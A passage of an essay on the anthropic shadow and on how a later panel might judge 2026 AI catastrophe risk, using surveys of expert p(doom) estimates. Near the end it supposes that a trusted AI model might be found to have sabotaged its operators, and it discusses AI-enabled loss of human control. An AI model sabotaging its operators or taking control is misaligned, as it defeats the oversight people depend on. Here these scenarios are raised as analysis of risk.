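Thomas finds the same mistake in both earlier attempts to deal with the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom left out the fact that no vacuum decay had reached Earth's region. When Thomas includes it, the 95% lower limit on the average interval between decays rises from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues adjusted for the shadow, they took for granted that humans had survived long enough to do science, although that survival is evidence of a low risk. Thomas's full calculation gives their original, unadjusted limits, even if science takes a fixed time to develop.

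### Whether your own existence counts as evidence

Thomas's argument requires that Jack can learn something from being alive. Crisford (2022) defended this earlier, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000, and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If she learned nothing from surviving, she would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for players who switch. Jonas Moss had argued in a comment that the player learned nothing, but he changed his mind after this exchange.

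Philosophers have proposed different rules for using one's own existence as evidence:

- **The self-sampling assumption** tells you to reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers in your *reference class*, the group of observers you count as relevantly like you.
- **The self-indication assumption** tells you to treat your existence as evidence that there are many observers. If two possible worlds are otherwise equally likely, you should give twice as much weight to the one with twice as many observers.

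In a 2024 forum discussion of Thomas's paper, the user trammell checked whether the anthropic shadow holds under either rule. Suppose a world lasts at most two years, and its risk of ending after the first year is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. Someone alive in the second year should lower the probability that the risk was 50% from a half to about 36%, because 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36. Both rules give this answer, whereas a full anthropic shadow would leave the probability at a half.

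The two rules disagree slightly if the world might last a third year and faces the same risk again at the end of the second. Someone in the second year should then put the probability of the higher risk at 40% under the self-sampling assumption and 36% under the self-indication assumption. The self-sampling figure is four points higher because of the *doomsday argument*, which holds that people who find themselves early in history should expect history to be short. Survival lowers the estimated risk under both rules.

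Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, added a second planet to the two-year example. The self-sampling assumption then gives 38.5%, while the self-indication assumption still gives 36%. Finnveden first called this difference an anthropic shadow, but trammell replied that it was another effect of the doomsday argument, and Finnveden found this convincing.

Crisford found one way to preserve the full shadow, which requires a very large number of inhabited planets and a reference class that includes only observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Some planets will then reach the second year however high the risk is, so there will always be second-year observers. Being one is therefore no evidence that the risk is low. Crisford objects that this reference class is arbitrary and hard to define outside a simplified model. It is unclear, for example, which year on an alien planet corresponds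 to 2026 on Earth.

Thomas prefers not to make ordinary reasoning about chance depend on these rules. The rules concern what a person should believe before knowing who or where they are, a situation nobody is normally in. He thinks that someone who knows a coin's chance of landing heads should expect heads with that probability, even if the result affects how many people will exist. He acknowledges this is one of the more controversial steps in his argument.

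Some writers still rely on the anthropic shadow. The forum entry *Anthropic shadow* presents the underestimation of extinction risk as an established effect. Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, extends the idea to the near future, arguing that only worlds that survive will contain memories or simulations of their history. This argument uses a version of the self-sampling assumption that samples moments of experience instead of whole lives, so it is open to the same questions about reference classes.

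### Good reasoning in an unrepresentative group

Survivors can judge their own evidence correctly even when their conclusions, taken together, give a wrong picture of all the worlds that once existed. Suppose the chance of an eruption before each generation is 1/2 in a million worlds and 1/11 in another million, and life again survives one eruption in ten.

| | Worlds where *P* is 1/2 | Worlds where *P* is 1/11 |
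|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Surviving to the 11th generation | About 1,400 | About 391,000 |
| Surviving with exactly one eruption on record | About 540 | About 38,600 |

Someone in Jack's position who finds one eruption and concludes that *P* is 1/11 will be right in about 98.6% of the worlds with that record. He would do much worse if he multiplied the frequency by 5.5 to correct for the shadow. Yet selection lowers the average value of *P* from 29.5% across all two million worlds at the start to 9.2% across the survivors. The formula *m* − *v*/(1 − *m*) describes the same effect for a single danger.

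Both sides in the dispute are therefore partly right. Among the worlds where *P* is 1/2, nearly all survivors who trust their records will underestimate the danger. But a survivor does not know that she is in one of those worlds, and her record makes it unlikely. The shadow is a serious problem for someone averaging survivors' estimates across all surviving worlds, but not for a survivor judging the danger in her own.

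Will Howard, another participant in the discussion of Thomas's paper, at first thought that this selection should also change survivors' decisions. He imagined a player who survives many draws from a jar in which a red ball means extinction, and who must then choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of extinction. After a long run without a red ball, a player who reasons in the ordinary way will always draw again, even if the chance of red is above 10%. Howard thought this showed that the reasoning was faulty. He then simulated the game and concluded that ordinary reasoning was the player's best strategy. Safe jars are more common among survivors than among all players, and the difference exactly matches how much survival should reassure them.

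What survivors learn about their own world may not apply to others. In the same discussion, trammell pointed out that Earth's long record is growing evidence that Earth is hospitable to life, but that we would be wrong to infer that other planets are too.

### One survival and a long record

Thomas's conclusion that the observed frequency is a good guide depends on a long record. In Jack's example, surviving 11 generations favours the lower chance of eruption by 281 to 1, but surviving one generation favours it by only 1.7 to 1. After surviving only one generation, Jack's estimate would depend mostly on what he had thought beforehand.

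The same is true of a danger that nobody could survive. The table shows the highest constant risk per period that would still leave at least a 5% chance of an unbroken record.

| Periods survived | Highest risk per period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 200,000 | 0.0015%, or about 1 in 67,000 |

Surviving one period rules out very little, because people would survive 99% of the time if the risk was 1% and still half the time if it was 50%.

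A long record is informative only about dangers that were present throughout it and have not grown since. Turchin and two anonymous co-authors, who defended the anthropic shadow in 2022, compare Earth to an overinflated balloon. They suggest that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and that a small human disturbance, such as warming that pushes the climate past an unknown tipping point, could trigger it. Thomas's argument undermines their claim that survival cannot show that such catastrophes are rare. But their warning about new disturbances does not depend on the shadow, because Earth could have lasted this long without such a disturbance and still be vulnerable to one.

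Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise restrict their limits to natural risks that have stayed constant or declined. They compare these limits with Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war in 1962. If his lower figure of one in three was right, and one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious limit of 1 in 14,000. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival cannot rule this out, because by 1962 nuclear weapons had existed for only 17 years.

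## What a later panel would say about AI catastrophe risk

Suppose a panel meets in 2060 to judge how great the risk of an AI catastrophe was in 2026. It will have a record of only 34 years of survival. If the annual risk of extinction were constant, that record would rule out only risks above about 8% a year, and the risk from a fast-changing technology is unlikely to be constant. The panel will therefore need other evidence, including what people in 2026 thought the risk was.

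### Current estimates

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a three-year project that surveys the same experts repeatedly. In May and June 2026, its organisers asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

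Other recent figures concern different events. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports forecasts made by AI systems in a project called AIRO. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a Metaculus estimate as of March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's older study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger.

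| Who gave the estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | AI kills about 10% of people | Under 5% by 2050 |
| Metaculus forecasters | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | About 3% by 2100 |
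| Sceptics in the 22-person study | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% by 2100 |
| Concerned experts in the same study | The same | 20% by 2100 |
| AI researchers in 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, no date |
| Harvard audience before the event | Nearly the same | Mean 50.5%, no date |

Individual estimates differ even more. People in the field call their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe *p(doom)*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives examples ranging from effectively zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said he thought the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade was above 10%.

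Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a wider category of catastrophe. Estimates also depend on how researchers ask. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, cites an experiment in which this changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other improbable events.

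AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) defends the 5% median from the 2023 survey against the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This answers the suspicion well, but we would also expect it if many people say "5%" when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". A panel in 2060 with an exact record of the answers could therefore still be unsure what these researchers believed.

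### Why disagreement is a poor measure of variance

The average chance of extinction in surviving worlds depends on how much that chance varied among the worlds that seemed possible beforehand. Nobody has surveyed that variance, and the spread of people's answers is not a direct measure of it.

Two people can both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% and still expect different findings from a later panel. One is sure that advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The other thinks there is a 10% probability that it is certain to kill everyone and a 90% probability that it is harmless. A survey that asks only for a single p(doom) would record the same answer from both. But if the first person is right about the possible worlds, accurate panels in surviving worlds will report a 10% chance, and if the second is right, they will all report zero.

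The spread of answers can also be too large. If one expert counts only extinction and another includes disempowerment, their answers will differ even if they agree about everything that might happen. Discussion doesn't seem to remove the disagreement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters debated for four months with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

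Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. Doubling the spread between experts to account for the half that disagreement misses would not be a sound correction for AI risk, though, because these proportions cover all of LEAP's questions. Many of those questions are about how far and how fast AI will develop, and uncertainty about that is different from uncertainty about the chance of a catastrophe.

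Extreme possibilities lower the later panel's estimate more than a gap between two moderate camps does. If the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned experts' 20% are equally likely to be the true chance of extinction, the average is 10.1% beforehand and 9.0% among surviving worlds. If instead there is a 95% probability that the true chance is 5%, and a 5% probability that it is 90%, the average beforehand is similar, at 9.3%, but it falls to 5.5% among surviving worlds. How far the panel's estimate is likely to fall therefore depends largely on how much weight one gives to very high estimates like Yampolskiy's.

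Selection has much less effect on the catastrophe in LEAP's question, since up to 90% of people could survive it and hold an inquiry.

### If nothing goes wrong

If AI has caused no major disaster by 2060, three effects could lead the panel to judge the risk lower than a careful observer would have judged it in 2026.

The effect of selection is the easiest to calculate, but it is small unless a very high chance of catastrophe was plausible. The effect of hindsight bias is the least certain, because the experiments don't settle whether people understate a past danger when no harm followed. Precautions could matter more than either, because people may forget them or decide they were unnecessary.

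MIT's 2026 study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives an idea of how much precautions could help. It collected the views of 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants typically see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more if nobody acted to reduce the risk. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks reached that level, according to the University of Queensland (2026). The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low and included any losses above $100 billion.

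If the experts were right and nobody acted, the expected number of catastrophes from those 18 risks would be at least 18 × 10% = 1.8. Suppose for simplicity that the risks were independent, that each was exactly 10%, and that the remaining kinds of risk were negligible. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would then have been 15% without mitigations (0.9¹⁸) and 59% with them (0.9⁵).

After five quiet years, a panel could therefore reasonably suspect that the experts had been wrong or that someone had acted to reduce the risk. As with the millennium bug, the panel could not tell which from the quiet alone. Panelists who assumed that the mitigations had achieved nothing would conclude that the experts had been far too gloomy.

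Rarer dangers leave even less evidence. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of AI and biological risk, the median expert put the baseline annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. The chance of ten years without the kind of epidemic studied would be 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher one. If safeguards later brought the risk back down, the record of epidemics would contain little evidence that it had ever been five times as high.

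Some precautions will be on record, such as the US government's order in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If decades pass without a disaster, that outcome would fit both a historian's account of the order as an overreaction and another's account of it as the moment when governments began to take control of the danger.

### If a smaller disaster happens

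LEAP's experts think the record will probably include at least one serious AI incident. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

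After such a disaster, hindsight would push estimates up. Suppose a panel should put the disaster's probability at 5%, but knowing it happened doubles the odds the panel gives, as being told the outcome roughly did in Fischhoff's first experiment. The panel would then report about 9.5%. Some increase would also be legitimate, because disasters happen more often in dangerous worlds than in safe ones.

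A disaster's effect on later estimates of *extinction* risk is harder to predict. A failed power grid that killed 200 people would be weak evidence that AI could have killed everyone. But the photographs, trials and public inquiry that followed might lead people to see 2026 as a reckless time in general, and so to raise their estimates of extinction risk too. This is only a guess, because the hindsight experiments measured how people judged the outcome they had heard about, not a far worse one that it brought to mind.

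A disaster could even lower the panel's estimate. Some LEAP forecasters thought a warning event would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. If that happened, panelists might decide that extinction had never been likely, because a smaller disaster was bound to come first and prompt governments to act. But nobody in 2026 knew that the smaller disaster would come first, or that governments would respond well to it.

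### If people survive but lose control

People would survive some of the outcomes they now call doom. The 2023 survey counted "permanent and severe disempowerment" together with extinction. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

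In such a world, a panel might still meet in 2060, but whoever was in control could choose its members, limit what they read or write their conclusions for them. Its verdict would then be of little use, and could be too low or too high. A regime that had taken power with the help of AI might insist that there had never been any danger, or it might exaggerate the danger of 2026 to present its own rule as a rescue.

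A partial loss of freedom could also affect a panel. If AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert sees a roughly 25% chance that by 2040 two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian. Panelists in those countries might be free to discuss old AI systems but not what their own government had done with them.

Anyone who writes a forecasting question about a panel's verdict should therefore specify both that humanity survives and how the question resolves if the panel is not independent. Otherwise, a forecaster who expects people to lose control has to guess which verdict their new rulers would want.

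### What could raise the estimate later

McNamara raised his estimate of the risk of nuclear war 30 years after the Cuban missile crisis, when he learned that Soviet warheads had been in Cuba. A later panel on AI could make similar discoveries in at least three places.

Recorded incidents are one source of evidence. Harford mentions a hack of servers at the AI company Hugging Face, carried out using language models. Investigators could collect such incidents and estimate how likely each was to have become much worse, as engineers do for incidents at nuclear plants. A long list alone would not show that the risk was high, because each incident might have had almost no chance of leading to catastrophe.

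Companies' internal documents could show what their staff knew. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The statement gives no probability. Private messages and test results might show whether the signatories had 1% or 30% in mind, and why. Those records would help a panel judge what probability was warranted for those insiders, but not for anyone else.

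Later accounts cannot replace such documents, because figures change quickly as people repeat them. About a week after Hubinger's remark about "the next decade", Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted it correctly but a few lines later misdescribed it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030.

The third source of evidence is the AI models themselves. If companies keep copies of their 2026 models, researchers can run them again thousands of times, whereas nobody can rerun Captain Savitsky's decision about the torpedo in the Cuban crisis. With better tools, researchers might find that a model everyone trusted would have sabotaged its operators under certain conditions, or that a model that alarmed people was harmless. This would resemble the laboratory test that showed the die was loaded. Rerunning the models would reveal less about the systems people in 2026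 feared most, which nobody had built yet, or about how governments and companies would have reacted.

A forecaster should be careful about assuming that such discoveries will be alarming. If she expects them to raise her own estimate on average, she already has reason to believe the higher figure and should adopt it now. She can consistently expect them to raise the *panel's* estimate only if she thinks that estimate would be too low without them.

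### A low verdict could be correct

It would be a mistake for people who think the risk in 2026 is high to use all this to dismiss any reassuring verdict in advance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. If they are right, a panel that reports that the risk was very small will have judged it more accurately than most of the people who worried about it in 2026.

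Forecasts of smaller events can help decide between these views before any panel meets. The chance that AI causes no event by 2050 that meets LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion is 65% according to the public and 30% according to the superforecasters. If no such event occurs, that would favour the public's figure by about two to one, though one such result would not settle much about extinction. Harford similarly points out that AIRO's forecasts include disasters small enough to observe, from which we might learn something about larger ones.

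### Whether there is a figure to underrate

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) raises a deeper objection. It describes such probabilities as speculation made to look rigorous through "pseudo-quantification". If nobody in 2026 had a sound basis for any figure, a later panel could hardly be faulted for putting the risk too low.

Others share some of these doubts. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whom Harford quotes, called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts necessarily lack a track record on advanced AI, which makes their forecasts hard to calibrate.

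AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government deciding whether to hurry or regulate a technology is already acting on a guess about the danger, so it may as well hear the guesses of people who know the subject. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts let people track whose predictions about AI turn out to be accurate.

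These replies are good reasons to ask for numbers, but the evidence in 2026 may have supported only a range, not one particular number. Suppose a reasonable person could have defended any estimate of extinction risk between 1% and 20%. A panel that answered 3% would then not have underrated the risk, even if most worried experts had said 15%. A panel that answered 0.01% would still be wrong about what the evidence supported. The objection therefore makes small errors impossible to establish, but it doesn't excuse every low verdict.

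A later panel would struggle to determine how likely an AI catastrophe was as of 2026, because much still depended on decisions that nobody had yet made. Its only definite figures would be the recorded estimates.

### Forecasting the verdict

Someone who forecasts the panel's answer is predicting what other people will say, which can differ from what she believes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presented some answers from the institute's own survey as the probabilities that experts gave to different scenarios of AI progress, but the question had asked experts to predict how later panelists would judge which scenario had come true. The institute corrected the report after readers objected.

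The difference can be large. An expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the later panelists to call it rapid. She would then enter 25% for rapid progress, although she gives it no chance.

The same applies to extinction. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 thinks the chance of extinction from AI by 2060 is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, so her estimate is 16%. She expects a panel to discover the true chance in its own world.

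- If panels report the chance without bias, their average verdict in surviving worlds will be 13.7%.
- If hindsight also divides the odds of extinction by 1.4, as it did for a forecast of 40% in the Nixon study, the average will be 10.6%.
- If the question asks for the warranted probability instead, selection drops out, and the same amount of hindsight bias lowers 16% to 12%.

She can therefore forecast that the panel's verdict will be 10.6% and still believe that the risk is 16%. Someone who mistakes her forecast for her p(doom) will put her p(doom) about a third too low.

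Her forecast could equal or exceed her own estimate of 16%. Suppose she thinks 30% of surviving worlds will have had a smaller AI disaster, regardless of their extinction risk, and that panels in the other 70% will report 10.6% on average. If the panels that had seen a disaster reported 20%, the overall average would be about 13.4%. It would exceed 16% only if those panels reported more than about 29%.
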